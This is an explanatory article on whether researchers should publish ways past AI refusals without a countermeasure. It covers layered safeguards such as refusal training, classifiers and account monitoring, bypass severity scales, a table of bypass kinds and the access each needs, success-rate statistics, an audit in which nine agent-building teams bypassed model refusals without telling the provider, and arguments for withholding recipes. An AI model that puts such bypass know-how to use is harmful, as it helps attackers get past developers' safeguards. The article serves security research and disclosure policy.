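# Publishing ways past AI refusals without a countermeasure: the practice, the objections and the defences of it

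## What safeguards do, and what papers on defeating them report

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast body of text, and some of what it learns could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A bypass, more commonly called a jailbreak, is a technique that gets the model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Researchers have been publishing bypasses since the AI boom began in late 2022. Some of their papers include a remedy, but many others only show that a safeguard fails. People who work on AI security disagree about whether papers without a remedy do more good than harm.

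What a bypass gives an attacker depends on which safeguard it defeats, and a commercial model usually has several.

### From request to answer

The first safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model. Straight after its initial training, a model will often explain how to buy illegal firearms or make dangerous substances from household goods if a user coaxes it. According to The Indian Express, developers usually address this by using reinforcement learning on thousands of requests that the model should not answer, until it also refuses forbidden requests it has not seen before. This works only partly. Kumari, in *Explained*, a Business Standard primer from November 2026, attributes the weakness to a gap between two aims of the same training, which teaches the model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them.

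Developers can add safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they work on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company released in June 2026. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task in the request, or harmful material in the output, it blocks the response. The user gets a notice, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. An attacker therefore has to get the model to comply with a harmful request and also keep the classifier from detecting it.

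The remaining safeguards apply to accounts. Access limits determine who can use which model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Companies also monitor accounts by reviewing past use for patterns of abuse, and can then ban the accounts responsible. According to The Indian Express, this is how Anthropic discovered that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Experts cited in the article think monitoring is flawed too, because companies have a huge volume of activity to watch and hesitate to shut out legitimate customers. Monitoring also catches people only after they have received some answers.

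*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes two other places where developers can intervene. They can use the standing instructions that they put ahead of every conversation, and they can use software to steer an answer or cut it off partway as the model generates it. The survey also notes that extra classifiers and repeated passes through the model slow the service down and can multiply the cost of each answer.

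Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth", and a spokesperson told reporters that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." The company is promoting its own system, but the description does explain why people who disagree about whether a model has been broken are often talking about different safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that within days of Fable 5's launch a security researcher announced having broken its safety controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not get past the classifiers. Both could be right if the researcher had got past the refusal training on material the classifiers were never meant to catch.

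Published scores have the same ambiguity. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) on local machines with no safety classifiers. This is sensible because it reproduces what a motivated attacker would face, but it means the index compares whole systems with models alone.

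### The safety margin, and why a bypass can be trivial

A classifier has to draw a line somewhere, and in cybersecurity the line runs through work that attackers and defenders have in common. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts that work into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system. The classifiers should block all of it.
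- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing or writing exploits. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways of telling who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find. Much of this gets through, and the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing patches. It should pass, though some of it gets caught.

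The safety margin is the harmless or nearly harmless work that the classifiers block. Anthropic tunes them to pass only requests that look very clearly safe. A larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but also blocks more ordinary ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Safeguards can block a wide margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, as they did in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model was released with almost all biology queries blocked. In August a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected this to help mostly with everyday requests, such as interpreting lab results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. In the first weeks after release,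 then, a user who talked Fable 5 into explaining an ordinary blood test might technically have bypassed a safeguard without putting anyone in more danger.

An argument in June 2026 centred on the margin. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The finding led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic maintained that the technique reached only into the margin. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious stake in that result. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers essay on how outsiders report such findings, calls the case "alleged" and lists it among the limited bypasses that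 are "still dangerous".

Anthropic distinguishes three grades of bypass. A minor bypass gets only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal bypass works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal bypasses because causing serious harm usually takes several steps, and a universal bypass is likely to cover all of them.

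Anthropic's published draft severity scale for cyber bypasses runs from 0 to 4 and is based on four scores. Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it is zero, the scoring stops. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks the bypass works on. Ease of weaponization is how much effort it takes to run an attack once the attacker has the bypass, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can get it.

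The baseline changes over time, so a bypass can lose its importance without anybody fixing it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw that month would rate as severe, assuming nothing else could find it then. The same bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a very similar draft in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, this draft too lets capability gain cap the final rating, and the Forum advises against relying on it until the comment period has closed. Both drafts cover only hacking, so neither applies to a bypass that yields help with a pathogen.

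### How bypasses differ

Xu and colleagues give a compact definition. A harmful request $P$, which the model would normally refuse, goes through some transformation $T$, and the model $M$ answers the transformed version:

$$R = M(T(P))$$

The bypass succeeds if a judge comparing the answer $R$ with the original request $P$ finds that $R$ does what $P$ asked. The judge does not see the transformed version of the request, which may look nothing like $P$.

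This section covers attacks on a model that has already been trained. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates these from attacks that interfere with the model's training, and that distinction matters more for publication than the dozens of names given to individual techniques. The table lists each kind of bypass with the access it needs and the safeguard it defeats.

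| Kind of bypass | Access it needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker words a refused request differently. | The ordinary chat or programming interface | Refusal training, and the input classifier if there is one |
| The attacker spreads a request over a conversation. | The ordinary interface | Refusal training, and any check that treats each message alone |
| The attacker uses another medium, such as images or sound. | An interface that accepts that medium | Refusal training and classifiers built mainly for text |
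| The attacker retrains the model on a small amount of data. | A retraining service, or the model's own files | Refusal training |
| The attacker alters an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses. | The downloaded files | Refusal training; the developer's other safeguards no longer apply |

Surveys usually call the first sort of access black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access means that the attacker can see all of the model's internals. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts a grey area between the two, for attackers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its next words or can retrain it in a limited way.

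Most published methods need little access to the model. Of the 34 that Xu and colleagues list, 28 work through the ordinary interface, and three of those also use a stand-in model that the attacker runs separately. The survey deliberately leaves out retraining, so its count doesn't apply to the last two rows of the table.

Those last two rows differ from the others in what a developer can do afterwards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that the developer of a closed model keeps control of it, and can change it, limit access, take it offline and monitor how people use it. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The same article describes a pilot benchmark that found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that people had altered to remove refusals.

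Prompt injection is a related but separate problem, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that somebody else's AI system will process, such as a web page. Mao and colleagues count attacks of this general type, on systems that act on a user's behalf, as jailbreaks. But the user is the victim in these attacks, while the dispute about publishing bypasses mostly concerns users who want the harmful answer for themselves.

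### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every bypass paper reports an attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests on which the bypass obtains a harmful answer. With $N$ test requests, and the same judge as before,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests for which Judge}(R_i, P_i) = \text{true}}{N}$$

The judge may be a person or another model, and either can be wrong. Even with a perfect judge, the figures would be hard to compare because papers use different denominators.

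Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) during a public contest in November 2026. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) got at least one break. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 25 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one break. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent (people learn from their failures) and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Still, it suggests that a low success rate per attempt is little reassurance against a patient attacker. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

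In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent under $50 on tests in which their misinformation requests succeeded 100% of the time against chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time against Google's and OpenAI's. The difference between those rates and the 2.8% can't show whether safeguards have improved, because the 2025 tests involved older models, a milder harm and professional testers. Xu and colleagues add that a high-scoring bypass can fail to reproduce, and that two bypasses with similar scores may exploit different weaknesses and call for different defences.

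Some testers now measure safeguards by the cost of defeating them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, and the testers found hundreds of reliable bypasses against the two weakest models. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this was one team using one set of attacks. AI Frontiers mentions a universal bypass that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

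The word "universal" can also mislead, because it refers to the range of harmful requests a technique unlocks, not the range of models it works on. Some techniques do carry over from one company's model to another's. Researchers in Italy, for example, got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems with a single way of rewording requests. The range of models matters a good deal for publication because it determines how many developers would need to hear about the finding.

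### How much a paper gives away

Two papers on the same bypass can differ greatly in what they let a reader do, depending on which of four levels of detail they give.

1. **Existence.** The paper states that a bypass exists, which model it affects and perhaps what it obtained.
2. **General class.** The paper also names the type of weakness, at about the resolution of the table above.
3. **Full recipe.** A competent reader could repeat the attack from the description.
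4. **Ready-to-use material.** The authors release working code, or the prompts themselves.

Academics tend to publish at the fourth level. Xu and colleagues mark 28 of the 34 methods in their survey as having public code. The share across all bypass papers could well be lower, because a method has to be prominent to get into a survey, and available code helps make it prominent.

How much each further level of detail helps an attacker depends on the bypass. If the bypass needs heavy computation, someone who knows only its general class still has most of the work to do, and released code removes nearly all of that work. If it depends on wording, knowing the general class may be enough to work out most of it. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by giving the full discoverability score to a technique that is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. A technique that takes months of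 specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

On that scale, publishing a recipe directly raises discoverability, and releasing code probably also makes weaponization easier. Neither changes capability gain. A fully published recipe for getting something a search engine provides would still score zero overall, which is why so much of the later argument is about uplift.

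### Attack-only papers and their borderline cases

An attack-only paper is a publication that reports a bypass and neither proposes nor tests a countermeasure. A countermeasure is a concrete step that reduces the risk the paper reveals, such as a defence the authors have tested, a report to the developer, or a decision to restrict who gets the recipe. FAR.AI's leaderboard is not attack-only by this definition, even though its testers found hundreds of bypasses, because FAR.AI launched it with a minimal standard made up of defences that other developers already run.

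Three sorts of paper sit near the edge.

The first approach is to tell only the developer. The label doesn't apply here, since a private report can lead directly to a fix. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that by its own figures blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during routine coding. But a report doesn't guarantee a fix. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic in 2026 about a way to get Claude to attack computer networks, and weeks later the loophole was still open. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. Nor does a report to one developer protect users of another company's model with the same weakness, or fix open-weight copies already on people's machines.

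Some papers close with only generic advice, such as that developers should strengthen their safeguards or that the field needs more research. No one could act on that advice, so it is not a countermeasure, and these papers are attack-only. The distinction gets harder to draw as the advice gets more specific. A proposal to screen outputs for one named type of content counts as a countermeasure even if the authors never tried it, because a developer could build it and the definition requires only a proposal.

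The hardest paper to classify is one that breaks a defence others had claimed was strong. It may report attacks designed against that particular defence, a practice known as adaptive evaluation, show that the defence fails, and offer nothing in its place. Such a paper does test a defence, but one that turned out not to reduce the risk, so strictly by the definition it is attack-only. It is also the paper a developer would most want to read before spending a year building on the broken defence. Counting it together with papers that report yet another rewording of a refused request would make attack-only work look more useful than most of it is, or make this paper look less useful than it is.

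## How often papers name the danger and offer no remedy

Nobody appears to have counted how many bypass papers offer no countermeasure. The closest audit is *Recognition Without Mitigation*, in which Happe and Cito (2026) of TU Wien reviewed papers that present AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks. Of the papers they read, 57% mention that somebody could misuse the agent, but only 15% report a concrete step to prevent it.

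People who build such agents, like people who publish bypasses, must decide whether to release their code and whether to propose a defence. The agents also run on language models that may refuse to help with hacking, so some builders have to get past a safeguard before they can start.

### What the audit covered

Happe and Cito looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was a working agent, meaning software in which a language model chooses and executes the steps of an attack, such as scanning a network or gaining administrator rights. An agent qualified even if a person had to approve its commands. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, tools that only write exploits, and agents that only solve self-contained hacking puzzles.

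Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work, in June 2026 and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field exist only as preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential ones. That added 19, for a total of 54.

They scored every paper on eleven dimensions. Some came from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and others from the ethics rules that security conferences set for 2026. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two language models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) coded the same papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

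| Dimension | Result across the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 with a titled section, 17 with scattered remarks, 17 with neither |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 with several groups named, 24 with one |
| Impact and trade-offs | 4 with an explicit weighing and decision, 20 with harms and benefits noted, 30 with neither |
| Risk of misuse | 19 with a concrete example or impact, 12 with a bare mention, 23 with nothing |
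| Effect of future models | 2 with a warning of greater harm, 7 with only the benefits, 45 with nothing |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 with two or more independent measures, 31 with one, 5 with none |
| Ethics board | 1 with a screening, 9 with none where one seemed relevant, 44 not applicable |
| New software vulnerabilities | 1 with a report to the vendors, 53 not applicable |
| Guardrail bypass | 9 with a bypass and no report to the provider, 3 with a model chosen for its weaker guardrails, 42 not applicable |
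| Release of materials | 21 with public code, 6 with prompts only, 4 with access restricted for security reasons, 23 with no information |
| Advice to defenders | 4 with advice specific to language models, 13 with generic advice, 37 with none |

Happe and Cito co-wrote five of the 54 papers, which might have tempted them to be lenient, but they included one of their own among the nine with an unreported bypass.

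### How large the gap is

Thirty-one papers mention misuse, and eight papers contain a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three things as concrete: reporting a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attackers who use language models. Four of the eight teams restricted access, and the other four gave specific advice, such as setting traps that waste an automated attacker's time.

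The 4:1 gap that Happe and Cito report comes from applying a lenient standard to recognition, where any mention of misuse counts, and a strict one to countermeasures, where generic advice to defenders doesn't count. With the strict standard for both, 19 papers give a concrete example or impact of misuse and eight give a concrete countermeasure, a little over 2:1. With the lenient standard for both, the counts are 31 and 18, a little under 2:1.

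Generic advice probably deserves some credit here, because most of these agents automate well-known attacks, and Happe and Cito accept that ordinary hardening would help against them. The generic advice at the end of some bypass papers wouldn't deserve the same credit, because no developer could act on it.

The gap remains on either standard. Of the 31 papers that mention misuse, 15 offer no countermeasure of any kind. Happe and Cito also tried the most charitable reading they could think of, assuming that every team that said nothing about its code had withheld it on purpose, and that every team that took precautions in the lab had misuse in mind. On that reading, 52 papers recognise the danger and 38 offer a countermeasure. These counts are more useful as upper limits than as estimates, because they assume many good intentions that the papers don't state.

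Of the papers that mention misuse, 52% offer some countermeasure, even if only generic advice, compared with 9% of papers that don't. For concrete countermeasures the figures are 23% and 4%, but with so few papers that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

### Precautions for the lab

The most common precautions keep the experiment itself under control. Of the 54 papers, 49 (91%) describe at least one, such as running the agent on an isolated machine, having a person confirm its commands, or listing permitted targets in its instructions. These measures can stop the agent from accidentally attacking a stranger's computer during the study.

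Safeguards do very little once the study is over. Anyone who downloads the agent can run it outside the sandbox, remove the approval step and change the list of targets. Happe and Cito therefore conclude that safeguards commonly "protect the experiment, not the public". This isn't very surprising, since researchers would have to answer for an accident in their own lab, whereas misuse by a stranger would come later and might never be traceable to their paper.

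Nine teams (17%) deliberately bypassed the underlying model's refusals, and none of their papers mentions telling the model's provider. The practice goes back to the two early papers from which Happe and Cito started their citation search. They suspect that researchers now see a bypass as a by-product of building an agent rather than something worth reporting.

Researchers seem to treat conventional software flaws differently. The one team in the audit that found new vulnerabilities reported them to the vendors. One case proves nothing by itself, but reporting is an established practice in computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many security researchers evidently know how to report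 privately. The nine teams may not have thought of a model's failure to refuse as a vulnerability.

Three other teams contacted a provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed, but not about a bypass. The audit doesn't count this as a countermeasure, which seems harsh, because a provider could act on such a warning. Counting it would only raise the number of papers with a concrete countermeasure from eight to nine, because two of the three already count for restricting access to their agents.

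### Papers that released their materials

Half of the papers came with public code or printed the agent's offensive prompts. Happe and Cito compare these with the other half, which they label "withheld".

| | Released (27 papers) | "Withheld" (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of misuse | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Any countermeasure, including generic advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

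Only four of the 27 papers in the right-hand column explain that the researchers restricted access for security reasons. The other 23 contain no statement about release, and some of those teams may just never have tidied up their code.

Those four decisions to restrict access are also the only concrete countermeasures in the "withheld" column. All four papers with advice specific to language models are among those that released something. The two groups tie at 15% because restricted access counts as a countermeasure, and only the "withheld" group could take it.

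The remaining differences amount to a few papers each and may not mean much, but they do count against the idea that researchers who publish their code are less likely to have thought about misuse. Preparing code for strangers may even prompt researchers to consider who might use it.

For defenders, the worst combination is released material with no countermeasure, not even generic advice. Sixteen of the 54 papers (30%) fit this description. The authors acknowledge the risk of misuse in eight of them and don't mention it in the other eight.

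### How far the audit applies to bypass papers

None of these percentages can substitute for a count of bypass papers. Most of the teams that used a bypass did so only to run a penetration-testing experiment, whereas in a bypass paper the bypass is the main result. Its authors might be more likely to tell the developer, because they know they have found something, or less likely, because they regard publication as the report.

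A team may also have told a provider about the bypass and left this out of the paper, either for lack of space or because the provider asked for confidentiality. Happe and Cito describe a missing item as a reporting gap, not as an accusation. The 15% is therefore best read as the share of papers that document a concrete countermeasure, and the share of teams that took one could be higher.

Some discussion of ethics appears in 69% of the agent papers, against 27% of the 1,154 general security conference papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed. This comparison needs care because most of the conference papers without such a discussion dealt with theory, system design or detection methods and reported no specific vulnerability, so there was less to discuss. Only 159 of the conference papers discussed balancing or reducing the risks of the work, so agent builders are not alone in leaving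 this out.

### Partial counts of jailbreak papers

A proper count would need the share of bypass papers that include a defence, the share whose authors told the developer, and the share that come with working prompts. Nobody seems to have published the first two, and there is only indirect evidence on the third.

The balance between attack research and defence research is better documented. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, searched the literature from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. Screening left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. Attack research is clearly the larger body of work, but these counts don't show how many attack papers also test a defence. The difference between the two totals also doesn't mean that 53 attacks have no defence, since a single defence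 may work against many attacks or none.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, including 12 that present jailbreak benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, and 246 others on jailbreaks. Three quarters of the jailbreak benchmarks had an official public code repository. The only figure given for the other papers is 44%, which combines them with work on prompt injection and on models' false statements.

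That is far below the 28 of 34 in Xu and colleagues' survey of prominent methods, but the two figures are only roughly comparable, because Chu and colleagues' sample mixes attacks with defences and a public repository doesn't necessarily contain working prompts.

Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks in the study had ethical guidance in the repository, although most of the papers discussed ethics. One widely cited jailbreak benchmark had 1,803 responses from successful bypasses in its public files, with no such guidance. Someone who finds the files directly may never see any cautions in the paper.

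Without a private report, a developer has to learn about a bypass from the published paper, which may leave out necessary details. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on the security of language models, found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every paper. One pitfall was ambiguity about which model the researchers had used. A developer who can't tell which version failed will have trouble checking whether the current version still fails.

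### A paper that withheld its prompts and told no vendor

The disclosure statement in *ADVERSA* sets limits on what the public can see but leaves out the developers. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), working independently, tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and got past their safeguards in some cases. The statement explains that he withheld the successful prompts because exact templates could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. He also withheld the descriptions of two of the harmful tasks. He released the evaluation framework publicly, and other researchers could ask him for the prompts.

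He notified none of the three companies before publication. He reasoned that he had found no new technical vulnerability, because the prompts relied on general strategies that earlier papers had described.

This reason is at least stated, so readers can examine it. It is also partly plausible, since a company gains little from hearing again that a well-known type of attack exists. But the argument is inconsistent about how useful the prompts are. If the exact wording would help an attacker enough to justify withholding it, it could probably help a developer too, for example by showing which requests a classifier had missed. The companies also may not have known that their current models still failed against the attack, even though the general class was public.

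Owiredu-Ashley could reply that a company given the exact prompts might block only those. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) raises a similar concern, and would keep attack prompts, templates and code from the public partly so that developers can't tune their systems to the known test cases without making them safer in general. It would tell developers the general mechanism of the failure and which safety property it affects, and let authorised auditors or trusted reviewers see the full evidence under controlled conditions. Under that rule, Owiredu-Ashley could have kept his prompts private, but the three companies would have learned how their models had failed.

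## The view that bypass recipes should be withheld

MLCommons' rule is a moderate form of a wider view, which is that researchers who find a bypass should keep the recipe out of their papers. The case for this view has four premises:

1. Finding a bypass is the costly part. It can take a specialist months, and publication then gives the result away for free.
2. A published bypass works at once for anyone who can use the model, whether or not they understand why it works.
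3. Fixes are slow and partial, and each one covers only one developer's models.
4. An attack-only paper tells defenders little more than they would learn from a statement that the bypass exists and what class it belongs to.

If all four premises are true, a public recipe helps attackers far more than defenders. The argument depends most on the fourth, because if recipes helped defenders a great deal, the other three would show only that publishing them does some harm.

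### Dangerous data and dangerous ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In Bostrom's terms, a data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, and the working prompts or code for a bypass could be one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous because a capable person can fill in the details, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a potent option that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm, so knowing which are the most promising saves a lot of searching. A paper that ranks known bypasses by success rate could therefore create an attention hazard even if it contains nothing new.

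Keeping the recipe private removes most of the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard. Landymore reported in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* that Icaro Lab in Italy found prompts so effective against chatbots that it decided not to release them. But the lab had named the general kind of rewording it used, which Landymore describes as stupefyingly simple, so readers could have tried their own versions right away.

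Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Publicly announcing that some prompts are too dangerous to release carries a similar risk.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and he doesn't conclude that people should generally withhold dangerous findings. He ends the paper by describing two attitudes, one more guarded about research and one firmly committed to free inquiry, without choosing between them. One argument for free inquiry is that norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and convenient exceptions may weaken them. He also points out that people can reduce a hazard without suppressing anything, by putting less effort into discovering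 the information. For a bypass researcher, that could mean spending the next six months on a defence.

### What attackers gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a more systematic way to weigh a publication, which is to compare how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay used arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed those arguments too readily. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that does badly on it might still be worth publishing.

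On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by hearing about it from each other, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. For an attacker of skill $c$, a rough way to write this is

$$\text{gain}(c) = a(c)\,\bigl(1 - d(c)\bigr)$$

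where $a(c)$ is the chance that the attacker can apply the published material, and $d(c)$ is the chance that they would have got it without the publication. The gain is small for a novice who can't follow the paper and for an expert who would have found the technique next week. Released code changes the picture for the novice, because it raises $a(c)$ at low levels of skill. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the hacker's term for somebody who runs attacks that other people wrote. Experts gain less from the code because they could reconstruct it from the paper.

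Almost anyone can use a bypass that consists of wording, so how much a published recipe helps attackers depends mainly on how hard the technique was to find. That difficulty varies enormously between models. According to AI Frontiers, FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of bypasses against two leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The first premise looks weak for models like those, but much stronger for well-defended models, where a recipe gives away more. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents contest results in which more capable models were only a bit harder to break, and attributes a far larger gain in robustness, roughly 40-fold, to developers' targeted investment in classifiers and extra training.

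The second premise also needs a qualification, because a bypass gets an attacker an answer, which may be only one of the things they need. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a question of sufficiency, noting that some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without equipment, money or further knowledge. The model's reply is enough for someone who wants a convincing fraudulent letter, but someone who wants a chemical weapon still has to obtain the materials and make it.

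Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team would soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both considerations. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can use the others as an excuse. This is persuasive for papers that other teams might write next month, but less so for a recipe that has been online for a year, because withholding another copy prevents little except the attention hazard.

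### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already knew about the problem. A warning is redundant if a technology has one obvious misuse, but when a system has many hidden weaknesses, knowledge of a particular one is valuable.

Bypasses resemble the second situation, which counts against the fourth premise. The exact wording may be what a developer lacks, as with the prompts that Owiredu-Ashley withheld. AI Frontiers claims that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If that is right, the examples are very useful to anyone building the defence.

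People who favour withholding can answer that researchers should send the examples to the developer privately. That works for that developer, provided the researcher does send them and somebody reads them. The examples would also have to reach other affected developers and academics who work on defences.

The next factor in the framework is how many more people would work on a solution after publication. Only the developer of a closed model can change its safeguards, so a public recipe may reach thousands of readers without adding anyone who can install a fix. Outsiders can still design defences and test them on open-weight models.

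Whether a weakness has a good solution depends partly on its cause. A developer can retrain a classifier to catch a particular technique, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. But if the weakness comes from conflicting aims in the model's training, one such fix won't remove it.

Bypasses differ from many other AI misuses in whether a fix can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A bypass of a closed model exploits software that a single company runs and can change for all its users at once, much as the owner of a website can. Their conclusion therefore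 doesn't automatically apply to such bypasses.

Open-weight models are closer to another of their examples, a method that a researcher published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing physical locks all over the world. Developers likewise can't update copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore treats disclosure as riskier when an attack transfers between models or works on models that nobody can patch centrally.

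Withholding a bypass prompt protects very little when a model's weights are open, because anyone with the files can remove the refusals directly. Withholding seems most useful for a bypass that works on several well-defended closed models, because attackers have few substitutes and every developer needs time to respond.

### Withholding the recipe or withholding everything

In the moderate version of this view, researchers may report that a bypass exists and what class it belongs to, but should restrict access to the recipe and code. Supporters of the strong version think researchers should publish nothing about the bypass.

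MLCommons holds the moderate version of this view and has worked out its details further than most. Its benchmark tested eight open-weight systems with twelve known attacks, one of which it later left out of the results. MLCommons reported that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack and which broad categories of attack worked best, but it withheld the techniques it used within each category.

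MLCommons made its publication decisions on the basis that "published results cannot be recalled", and judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. It considered the severity, scale and reversibility of the harm, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they lacked information or material resources. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems.

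Publishing more is sometimes the safer choice, even when the subject is child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. It withheld them this time because it couldn't yet give proper margins of error, not because they might help attackers.

Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also take a moderate position in their AI Frontiers essay. They think non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but should let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. Happe and Cito's audit of hacking agents suggests that deliberate restriction is still uncommon in practice.

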